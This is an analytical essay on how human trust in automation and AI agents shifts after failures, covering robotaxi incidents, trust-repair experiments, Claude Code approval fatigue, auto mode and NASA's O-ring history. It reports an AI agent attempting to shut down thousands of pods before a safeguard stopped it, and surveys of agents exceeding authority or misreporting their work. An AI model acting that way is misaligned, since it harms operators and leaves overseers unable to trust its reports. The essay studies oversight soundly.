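|---|---|---|---|
| States the model would rank perfectly, out of 50 | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| States they would rank perfectly themselves | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Model's average error, in ranks | 5.1 | 6.5 | About 4.4 |
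| Their own average error, in ranks | 8.1 | 8.3 | About 8.3 |

Experience made people more realistic about how often the model would be exactly right. It also made them overestimate the model's average error by about half, although they estimated their own almost perfectly. They still expected the model to do better than themselves on both measures, so these estimates don't fully explain their reluctance to bet on it.

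Part of the answer may be that people prefer the human when they feel equally sure of both forecasters. After seeing the model err, participants had about as much confidence in it as in the human, and most chose the human. This fits Lee and Moray's proposal that people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. A public failure may therefore change what people do just by removing their greater confidence in the system, even if they don't come to think it is worse than a person.

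Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found a limit to their earlier finding. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This is more encouraging for people supervising AI agents, who can usually correct the agent's work, than for robotaxi companies, whose passengers can't adjust the steering.

### Does distrust spread to other makers?

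A failure by one company may lower trust in its competitors, but whether it should depends on the cause. A robotaxi crash caused by a part that every maker buys from the same supplier is evidence against all of them, while a crash caused by one company skipping a test is not evidence against the others. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the cause is common to all makers should lower their trust in the other companies by roughly a fifth as much as their trust in the company whose robotaxi crashed.

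People seem to generalise more readily from a machine's failure than from a person's. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), a set of experiments on AI in government services, Longoni, Cian and Kyung found that people who learned of one algorithm's failure expected another algorithm to fail too. People less often expected a second human official to fail after the first had. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than human beings. For AI agents this view may be partly correct, because products from different companies often run on the same underlying model. But generalising would be a mistake if the failure came from one company's settings or lack of supervision.

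Surveys by AAA, the US motoring organisation, are among the few with figures from before and after a public failure. In late 2017, 63% of American drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a month later the figure was 73%. In early 2019 it was 71%. The question was about self-driving vehicles in general, so if the crash caused the rise, distrust had spread beyond Uber. But a driver using Tesla's Autopilot also died in March 2018, and the surveys can't separate the effects of the two crashes.

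AAA's surveys show no such jump in fear after October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. In early 2023, 68% of drivers were afraid of self-driving vehicles, compared with 66% in early 2024. Perhaps most people whom a crash could frighten were already afraid. In some of the driving experiments, trust recovered after a single good trip, so fear may also have risen briefly and subsided between the annual surveys.

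Most other polls measure attitudes at only one point in time. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars, but one figure can't show whether any particular failure caused their unease. In *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, Broderick (2026) describes attitudes in the United States as warming.

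People's opinion of a company and their willingness to use it can also move in opposite directions. According to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*, Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more of them considered using it. This resembles the gap between trust and reliance that researchers find in operators, but it may have a simpler cause, since people are more likely to consider a taxi service once it reaches their city. Usage figures are also an unreliable measure of trust, because a company with a limited number of cars can lose many potential customers and still fill every seat.

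### Waymo's freeway pause

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, calling the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Several cars had driven into construction zones, and a video of another trying to get past police cars that were holding back traffic had gone viral, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order covered only California, but Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, which was five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

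Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo also said the freeway incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

The company's figures and the DMV's finding can both be right. Suppose that one mile in a thousand runs through a freeway construction zone, and that the cars have ten times as many injury crashes there as human drivers would. If they have 83% fewer everywhere else, the overall figure is still 82% fewer. An average over all driving can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation, and passengers need to know about both the average and the weakness. In Lee and See's terms, their trust needs high functional specificity, so that they can trust the cars on city streets and distrust them in freeway construction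 zones.

The DMV's response fits that idea. It restricted the cars on freeways but left them on city streets, where Sataua reports they were still giving more than half a million rides a week. It also acted on incidents in which nobody was hurt, whereas Dillon and Tinsley found that near-misses reassured people.

Members of the public who saw the video had less information, because it showed a car doing something alarming but not how often that happened. The 82% figure gives some of the missing context, but viewers have reason to discount it because it comes from the company and provides little information about freeway construction zones. Separate figures for those zones would be more useful to viewers, even if the results were worse. No published survey appears to show how the pause affected trust in Waymo or its competitors.

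### What Cruise left out

The Cruise crash began in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met regulators the next day. Its staff played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing that part of the video. Three weeks after the crash, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe enough for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the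 robotaxi business that December, citing the cost and the competition.

Research on trust between people distinguishes failures of competence, in which someone can't do the job, from failures of integrity, in which they break a principle such as honesty. The dragging was a failure of competence, and Cruise's omission of it from its account was a failure of integrity. The omission arguably did more damage to regulators' trust, because it gave them reason to doubt everything else the company told them. Reporting the crash in full would still have given regulators evidence against Cruise's cars, but it would also have given them a reason to trust its reports.

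An apology may also repair trust better after a failure of competence than after a failure of integrity. Quinn (2018), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions*, had 74 students choose taxi fares with the help of an automated system that failed in 20% of trials. After each failure, a message described it as a matter of competence or integrity, and then apologised or denied responsibility. Apologies repaired trust better when the message described the failure as one of competence. With denials, the type of failure described made no clear difference.

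The experiment compared apologies with denials and had no group that received neither, so it can't show that either was better than silence. It is also hard to know how students judged a taxi program's integrity. The idea came from a 2004 experiment by Peter Kim and colleagues, in which participants watched job candidates respond to an accusation of having filed an incorrect tax return. Denials worked better than apologies when the candidates were accused of dishonesty, but apologies worked better if evidence of guilt came out later. Companies whose systems fail in public should expect such evidence to come out, because cameras, customers and investigators produce records that the company does not control.

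Waymo kept most of its service in 2026, while Cruise lost all of its driverless permits in California. Candour may partly explain the difference, but Waymo's incidents injured nobody and Cruise's seriously injured a woman, so these two cases can't show how much each factor mattered.

### Apologies and acknowledgements

In the construction-robot experiment reported in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, an apology with no other corrective action restored less than half of the lost trust. After failing to deliver a block, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Average trust then rose by 8.6 points out of 100, recovering 44% of the loss. After the robot failed to report the right number of bricks, the same display raised trust by 7.7 points, recovering 38% of the loss.

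All 30 participants received the apology, so there is no way to know how much trust would have returned without it. They answered the questionnaire immediately after the failure and again after the apology, and some of their annoyance may have worn off in between.

After the first apology, ratings of the robot's warmth, such as how friendly and supportive it seemed, returned to the high 70s. Ratings of its competence had dropped to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s. This makes sense because an apology can show good manners but gives little information about whether the robot will bring the right block next time. An overall trust score combines the two ratings, which makes the repair look more relevant to reliance than it was.

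After the robot's first failure, 90% of participants would have given it another chance at a similar task, but after its second only 63% would, even though it apologized again. Some said that on a noisy building site, under time pressure, they would rather have the robot fix the problem than apologize. Among the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the first apology, but five people are far too few to draw a conclusion from.

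When a robot admits an error, it also shows that it noticed the error. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) compared three ways a robot can react to its own mistakes. Each of the 54 participants solved six puzzles with a robot arm, which made a mistake in three of them: it froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper on nothing. Each participant experienced all three reactions. In one, the robot carried on as though nothing had happened. In another, it said "Something might have gone wrong with me", apologised, and asked the participant to make any repairs. In the third, it named the mistake, apologised, and corrected any missing or misplaced piece itself.

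People trusted the robot more when it acknowledged a misplaced piece or failed grasp in either way than when it stayed silent. Naming and fixing the mistake was not clearly better than the vague admission. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest difference, but most of the benefit seems to have come from admitting the problem at all. Acknowledging the freeze made no clear difference. Some participants had taken it for ordinary processing time, so an apology may only have alerted them to a problem.

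Silence probably looked worse because the researchers had told participants beforehand that the robot could detect some of its mistakes and would try to correct those it fully detected. A robot that said nothing after a mistake had therefore failed both to solve the puzzle and to notice its error. People who expect no such ability might mind silence less.

The paper's abstract also says that repeating the same failure damaged trust less than a series of different ones. The results don't support this, since trust did not differ clearly between the two groups (*p* = .36). The groups did differ in how intelligent the robot seemed to them after its second failure. That makes some sense, because a recurring fault suggests one broken part while three unrelated faults suggest a poor design, but it needs a larger experiment.

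Some of the extra trust after an acknowledgement may be justified. If a robot makes an error in 10% of its moves and announces 80% of those errors, a person who checks only the announced ones will miss an error in 2% of moves. Without the announcements, the person would have to find the errors in all 10% unaided. But an operator who has heard one admission can't tell whether the robot announces 80% of its errors or 8%. In this experiment the researchers scripted both the mistakes and the admissions, so the admissions were not evidence that the robot could detect its own errors.

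### When an explanation restores too much trust

Developers often try to win back trust by explaining a failure. If the system has not improved, the explanation may move operators' trust closer to the system's actual reliability or further from it. Suppose a failure lowers an operator's trust to 0.60, and an explanation raises it to 0.75. If the system is right 80% of the time, the gap between trust and reliability shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05. If it is right only 55% of the time, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.20. Researchers who measured only trust would count both cases as equally successful repairs.

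In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students used an automated aid to help them judge whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of terrain. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

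Explaining an aid's errors is attractive because it persuaded the students in the 2003 studies, whereas statistics about the aid's performance had not persuaded most students in earlier experiments with the same task. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes those earlier experiments, in which students saw about 200 slides for three quarters of a second each and learned the aid's answer only after giving their own. The students then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Among those who had learned that the aid did far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers.

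Knowing why the aid makes errors can make them seem less alarming because they are less mysterious. The aid looked for contrasts that suggested a human shape, so it might plausibly mistake a shadow for a soldier. An operator who knows this no longer has to wonder whether the aid is broken. But the operator still doesn't know how often shadows cause errors, and the same explanation could apply equally well to an aid that is wrong on 40% of slides and one that is wrong on 10%.

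The same explanation could be very useful if operators used it to decide when to rely on the aid. Suppose a quarter of the slides contain confusing shadows, and an operator working alone is right 70% of the time with or without them. A good aid is right on 95% of the clear slides and 35% of the shadowy ones, or 80% overall. A poor aid is right on 70% and 30%, or 60% overall.

| What the operator does | Correct answers with the good aid | Correct answers with the poor aid |
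|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 70% | 70% |
| Always accepts its answer | 80% | 60% |
| Accepts its answer only on clear slides | 89% | 70% |

An explanation that only restores trust moves the operator from the first row to the second, which helps with the good aid and harms with the poor one. An explanation that shows the operator where the aid fails can lead to the third row, which is at least as good as the other two with either aid. This kind of explanation raises trust for some slides and lowers it for others, so average trust might hardly change.

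In one of the simulator experiments, telling drivers about malfunctions in advance almost removed the dip in their trust. That information may have been closer to this second kind of explanation. It did not make the car more reliable, but drivers could recognise the failure and knew that the car would stop safely.

To show whether an explanation restores calibration or only raises trust, an experiment on trust repair needs at least one system that does not deserve trust. Researchers could give the same explanation to people using a good aid and people using a poor one, and record how often each group accepts right and wrong answers. An explanation that restores calibration should make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If people accept more of both, by the same amount, the explanation has only made them less careful.

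## How do people who supervise AI agents adjust after errors?

People who supervise AI agents seem to behave much like operators of older automation. They check less after a run of good work, and they rely less on a model after seeing it make mistakes. Little is yet known about how they respond to a particular error at work, because usage figures count approvals and interruptions without linking them to earlier errors. Most of the evidence is about programmers, who adopted agents early.

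### Automatic approval and interruptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action by default. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people's use of it changed with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns versus 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

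These two trends are compatible. Users who approve each command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt. Users who let the agent run have to watch it and stop it when it goes wrong. A rise in automatic approval can therefore mean that people supervise at a different point without supervising less. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes programmers who also oversee an agent while configuring it, planning its work and verifying the results, and approval counts don't include this oversight.

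Stepping in after an agent has started acting works only for some errors. An operator who sees the agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and undo the changes, but a command that deletes a live database may finish before anyone can react. An operator who approves everything automatically relies on backups and other safeguards to protect against the fastest and most destructive errors.

The rise in interruptions may also be smaller than it looks, because experienced users may set longer tasks, with more actions per turn. If the average turn grew from five actions to ten, interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.9 per 100 actions. The comparison also leaves out people who abandoned the agent after a bad error. They never reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group includes only people who met no such error or kept using the agent after one.

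### How many dangerous commands do users catch?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't by itself prove they are careless, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of decline approval fatigue.

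The students who supervised a simulated life-support system showed no clear drop in checking over two hours. Perhaps they kept checking because that was what they had come to do, whereas a permission request interrupts a programmer who is trying to do something else.

Auto mode, an automated check that blocks risky commands, stopped 89.0% of the commands that the testers saw. Adding human review would have raised this only to 89.6%, because the testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. If they had caught these at their overall rate, they would have refused about 16.

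The company that makes auto mode published these numbers in its announcement making the mode the default for most users. The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people may be more careful with their own databases. Testers who got past 50 requests may also have differed from the rest.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude proposes before starting work. This suggests they save their attention for decisions they think matter, though it doesn't show that they reject the right plans. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites research in which people placed misplaced trust in plausible plans, and the plans they liked best were not reliably the ones that helped them.

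Programmers also say they relax with experience. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 31.8% of survey respondents reported paying less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times. One interviewee worried about permission requests at first, but they were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". *Waypoint* cites a study that followed reviewers over time and found that, as they saw more code changes written by agents, they approved more of them and wrote fewer comments on individual lines. Some of this shift was justified if the agents were improving.

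Relaxed review would matter less if people later checked for mistakes. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. The rest would have trouble finding a silent error or working out when it happened.

### What programmers report about trust and outages

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys its users every year. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that 33% trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code in 2025, down from 43% a year earlier, while the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* reports that more than 87% had some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year".

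Most of that jump may come from a change in the question. The 2026 survey asked people when they trusted AI, and the 87% includes everyone who trusts it for anything at all.

| Answer in 2026 (14,304 respondents) | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
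| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The most popular answer barely counts as trust under Lee and See's definition, which requires uncertainty and vulnerability, because someone who can easily verify the output has little of either. How people use AI is also consistent with caution. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so daily, but they mostly generate code in areas they know (67%), and far fewer use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems (20%).

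Another survey suggests that errors get through anyway. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and British companies said their organisation had suffered a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo (*Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, InfoQ, 2026). Undo sells tools for finding the causes of software faults, so it benefits if companies worry about them.

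The 81% is also less alarming than it sounds, because it counts companies with at least one such incident. If each company had 20 incidents of all kinds in six months and AI code played a part in 8% of them, about 81% of companies would have had at least one linked to AI. *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, from Sonar, which sells code-checking software, puts AI's share of new code at 65%. At that share, AI code would be involved in many incidents even if it were more reliable than human code. Judging its reliability would require comparing the number of incidents per change for AI and human code of similar difficulty.

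Undo's survey also found that 35% of AI-generated code goes live before engineers fully understand it. That makes it harder to learn from an outage, since the team may not know whether the agent, the instructions or older code caused it.

### Paying to use a model that makes mistakes

Experiments can link errors to later reliance more directly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Under the rules, their best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

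| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a chance if the tool keeps the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Participants bid less after seeing more errors, as the older research would predict, but their bids fell far less than the tool's apparent value. In the Beta model with equal weights, the bids match those of people who began as if they had already seen 23 tasks, 9 of them successful. That would make sense if participants already had opinions about AI and the ten examples only partly changed them. Participants also had to write the prompts, so doubts about their own skill may have kept the bids low.

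Outside the laboratory, many people say that errors haven't changed their trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said this about hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Another 20% reported a slight loss of trust and 31% a significant one. Unchanged trust can be reasonable in someone who already expected errors. Some of those who lost trust had not known about hallucinations and probably lost it when they saw an example in the survey. They may have been accepting such errors for months before then.

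### An adviser's mistake, caught by an AI

When an AI assistant catches a person's error, it isn't obvious who gets the credit. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people play students planning their courses with a human adviser. In three of the six conditions, the adviser missed an invalid course at first. The adviser then found the error by checking a rule book, found it by consulting an AI assistant, or was alerted to it by an AI assistant that checked automatically. The other three conditions used the same arrangements without an error. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

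| Arrangement | Willingness to use the adviser again, no error (1–7) | After an error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.36 | 4.39 | −1.97 |
| Adviser consults the AI | 6.10 | 4.89 | −1.21 |
| AI checks automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | −0.61 |

People trusted the adviser much less when there was an error, even though the error did no harm. Without AI, average trust was 84.6 out of 100 when there was no error and 63.9 when there was one. The error's effect looks smaller when an AI helped, but the researchers' overall test found no clear difference between the three arrangements. The gap between the top and bottom rows would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison (*p* is about .03, calculated from the reported averages and spreads), but it is weak evidence because it is the largest of several.

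Catching the error did not clearly raise participants' trust in the assistant, though it should have, because a catch is evidence that a safeguard works. Participants had no way to verify the correction, and because the assistant was always right, their ratings may have had little room to rise.

When an automated check stops a coding agent's command, the agent is in the same position as the adviser. If the result carries over, operators would trust the agent less after each catch but would not value the check more. It may not carry over, because the participants were receiving advice, not supervising anyone.

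### Learning about a model that will soon be replaced

Lee and Moray's participants could learn about one pump over 60 trials, but AI developers replace their models every few months. After each replacement, an operator has to decide how much of the old model's record still applies. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) compares a model that changes this way to a kitchen knife that keeps changing its shape, weight and edge.

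Suppose an operator has seen 1,000 commands from the old model and 200 from the new one. The table shows their trust in the new model, calculated with the Beta model and equal weights.

| Amount of the old record that the operator counts | Reliability rises from 90% to 98% | Reliability falls from 98% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 commands | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| The equivalent of 100 commands | 0.95 | 0.93 |
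| None | 0.98 | 0.90 |

An operator who counts the old model's full record when judging a new one will be too suspicious of a better model and too trusting of a worse one. Judging the new model only on its own record works well after 200 commands but badly at first, since a model that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting all of its first 20 commands right. A cautious operator could keep a little of the old record and check the new model closely for the first few weeks.

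Users don't seem to reset their trust when a new model comes out. The Decoder reports that the independence people gave Claude Code grew steadily, without jumps at model releases. Anthropic's study also concluded that people allow models less freedom than the models can handle, based partly on an estimate that a model of the time could do some tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate was for a 50% success rate, and an operator who can't accept failure half the time has good reason to be stricter.

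A silent error may not be discovered until the model that made it has been replaced. The discovery is then better evidence about the developer's monitoring than about the current model.

### Fluent, uneven errors and many agents

An agent's wrong code can look as polished as its correct code. Programmers also lack the fixed set of readings that students in the life-support task could use to check a doubtful diagnosis. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, and their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review.

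Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure, such as an agent exceeding its authority or misreporting what it had done. Users thought the failures they rated most severe were also the hardest to notice. A failure seemed easier to notice to people who had experienced it than to those who only thought it plausible. Experience may teach people what to look for, as the early failure did in the life-support task. But people who miss a failure don't know they have experienced it, which would produce the same pattern.

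Better models can make this problem worse. Suppose 5% of an agent's commands contain obvious errors and another 5% contain subtle ones, and the operator catches 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. The operator sees errors in 5.5% of commands, but the true rate is 10%. If a new model cuts obvious errors to 1% and makes just as many subtle ones, the rate the operator sees falls by about two thirds, to 1.9%, while the true rate falls by only 40%, to 6%.

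An agent also does many kinds of work, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. An operator who sees 1,000 commands without an error can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.3%. But if those commands are spread evenly over 50 unrelated kinds of task, the operator has seen only 20 of each, and the error rate for any one kind could still be as high as 14%. People can't rely on how hard a task seems to them to judge whether a model will succeed, because models sometimes fail at things that people find easy. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, errors on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on complex ones (23 cents against 25), although earlier experiments had found that failing at an easy task reduces trust more.

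Supervising several agents at once leaves less time to learn about each. *Waypoint* cites a study of code-generation tools in which verification took 22.4% of session time. An operator who ran five agents at once and checked each one that carefully would need 112% of the working day for checking. But more agents also supply more evidence. If ten agents run on the same model with the same instructions, a team could learn as much in one day as it would from a single agent in ten, provided that someone collects the errors in one place.

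### Near-misses with AI agents

Anthropic describes three near-misses inside the company in which auto mode stopped Claude. In one, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which the software ran, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Anthropic presents these cases as successes for auto mode, but they are also evidence of what Claude will attempt. Anthropic does not report whether the engineers involved trusted Claude less or checked it more afterwards.

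Mittal and colleagues cite research by Pochampally and colleagues on "delegation regret". Users often felt regret when an agent overstepped the authority they had meant to give it, even if they rated the final result as successful. So a good outcome doesn't make people overlook everything an agent did to reach it, contrary to the strongest form of outcome bias.

No published study appears to have shown operators the same agent error and varied whether a safeguard caught it, luck prevented the harm, or the harm occurred. It is also unknown whether operators treat an agent whose error was harmless only by luck more like one that failed or one that never erred, and whether they learn more from catching an error themselves than from being told that an automated check caught it.

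Anthropic's tester experiment could be extended to study how people adjust after errors. Researchers could randomly tell each of the 910 testers who approved the dangerous command that it had destroyed data, that a planned backup had restored everything, or that a colleague happened to have a copy. They could then present a second dangerous command later in the session to see who had become more careful. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference in refusal rates as large as 14% versus 24%.

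## What do organisations learn from near-misses, and what gets them reported?

An operator who stops an agent's wrong command can read the next one more carefully. For colleagues to benefit too, the operator has to recognise the event as a near-miss and report it, and someone has to act on the report. Most of the evidence about these steps comes from spaceflight, aviation and medicine, where organisations have recorded near-misses for decades.

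### How NASA came to accept burned O-rings

Each of the space shuttle's two booster rockets came in steel segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings. In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joints opened slightly under load instead of closing, and the NASA engineer Leon Ray called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one ring, the deepest damage inspectors ever found on a primary ring in that kind of joint. Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

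As more rings came back damaged, NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable. In 1982 managers accepted that the second ring might not seal if the first one failed, but they continued the flights. On 28 January 1986 a joint leaked during launch and Challenger broke up, killing all seven people on board.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people in an organisation gradually come to treat a departure from their own standards as normal. In *System Effects*, she explains why the warnings did not alarm the engineers. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, and the engineers concluded they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the damage seemed to come from circumstances unlikely to recur. Eventually the damage became so routine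 that it looked like a sign that the rocket was working as predicted.

The standard could drift because reviewers compared new damage with what they had accepted last time. If reviewers accept damage up to 20% worse than the worst they have already accepted, five such decisions can raise the limit to about two and a half times the original, though no single decision looks reckless.

Managers also argued for flying on the grounds that a ring would have to burn about three times as deep before it failed, which they called a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected that the design allowed for no burning at all, so any burning showed that something was wrong.

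Safe returns were also much weaker evidence than they seemed. Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle on any given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000, as Jones (2019) recounts in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger. The chance of such a record was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so the record barely favoured the managers' estimate. The loss of Challenger on the next flight was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate.

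This happened without anyone having to hide anything, through what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. According to Vaughan, everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, but senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for the analysis and received their conclusion that the shuttle was safe to fly. NASA's safety staff could not run independent tests to challenge that conclusion.

Hindsight makes the pattern look clearer than it was. By Vaughan's own account, many shuttle parts showed anomalies on every mission, and NASA stopped flights to fix some of them, such as a cracked fuel duct. The theory describes how a dangerous anomaly came to look acceptable, but it helps much less in distinguishing that anomaly from dozens of harmless ones. Asking why a limit was raised may be more useful. Raising it is reasonable if engineers have found the cause and shown by testing that more damage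 is safe, but not if the main new evidence is that the last flight returned safely.

Jones, a NASA engineer, thinks the focus on culture misses an earlier cause. During the Apollo programme, NASA gave up numerical risk analysis because its leaders feared the figures would damage public support. It then designed the shuttle without a way for the crew to escape. Jones's argument is compatible with Vaughan's, because reviewers without a risk figure set in advance have little to compare the latest anomaly with except the previous one.

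NASA did not learn enough even from the Challenger disaster to prevent a second one. Foam had struck the shuttle on many launches before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003, and the programme manager said of the foam, "We were comfortable with it." The commission that investigated Challenger had asked for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff across the agency. NASA created the office, but each space centre kept its own safety organisation, funded by the activities it oversaw. The board that investigated Columbia blamed much the same organisational causes as Vaughan had found behind Challenger. This is not fully independent support for the theory, because Vaughan worked on the board's staff.

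### Which near-misses do airlines learn from?

Case studies of disasters leave out the organisations that noticed a warning and fixed the problem. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, looked for both outcomes in US airline data from 1990 to 2007. The study covered 64 airlines, according to The Enterprise's *Airlines don't learn enough from near-miss incidents*. It used a fixed-effects Poisson regression, which is suited to counts of rare events. This method compares each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between airlines, such as the routes they fly, can't explain the results.

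Airlines became safer after accidents, their own or other airlines', and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not become safer after near-misses without clear signs of serious danger. Madsen explains in Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* that airlines learned when a near-miss fitted a recognised category that people knew had caused accidents before.

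Airlines tended to overlook some near-misses, including faulty cockpit displays, false alarms, congested taxiways and the incapacitation of a crew member. An airline could be right to ignore some of these if they are harmless, because it misses an opportunity to improve only when there is something to learn from the event.

Some of the improvement after an airline's own accidents may also be chance, because an unusually bad spell is usually followed by a better one. This effect can't explain why airlines improved after other airlines' accidents, although new rules or equipment could have made the whole industry safer at once. The result for near-misses with obvious danger is encouraging because it shows that organisations can sometimes learn without harm occurring.

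People may not recognise a near-miss when the method they used has worked before. In March 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 came in steeply and fast at Burbank, California, overran the runway, broke through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. Pilots had got away with such "slam dunk" approaches before. Georgetown University reports that investigators thought the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway. Pilots who had earlier landed the same way on longer runways could have taken their success as proof that the technique worked, when the extra runway had saved them.

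### Safety climate and high stakes

In the experiment with the lucky project manager, NASA staff rated a near-miss almost as favourably as a success. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* examined two decades of NASA's unmanned missions to see whether an organisation can correct this. It linked near-miss reporting to the stakes of the project and to safety climate, which is the priority people believe their organisation gives to safety.

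Reporting figures alone can't show that people became better at recognising near-misses. A more important mission may be more complicated and have more near-misses, or it may have more engineers looking for them. If engineers report 10 of 20 near-misses on a routine mission and 20 of 40 on an ambitious one, the second mission produces twice as many reports even though its engineers are no more candid.

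Experiments can remove this problem by presenting everyone with the same near-miss, and the researchers later ran some. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) tested an inexpensive remedy for managers, changing what the organisation tells its staff. However, recognising a near-miss in an experiment is easier than reporting one at work, where the report may embarrass a colleague or delay a launch. A message about safety may also lose its effect if managers reward people for meeting the schedule.

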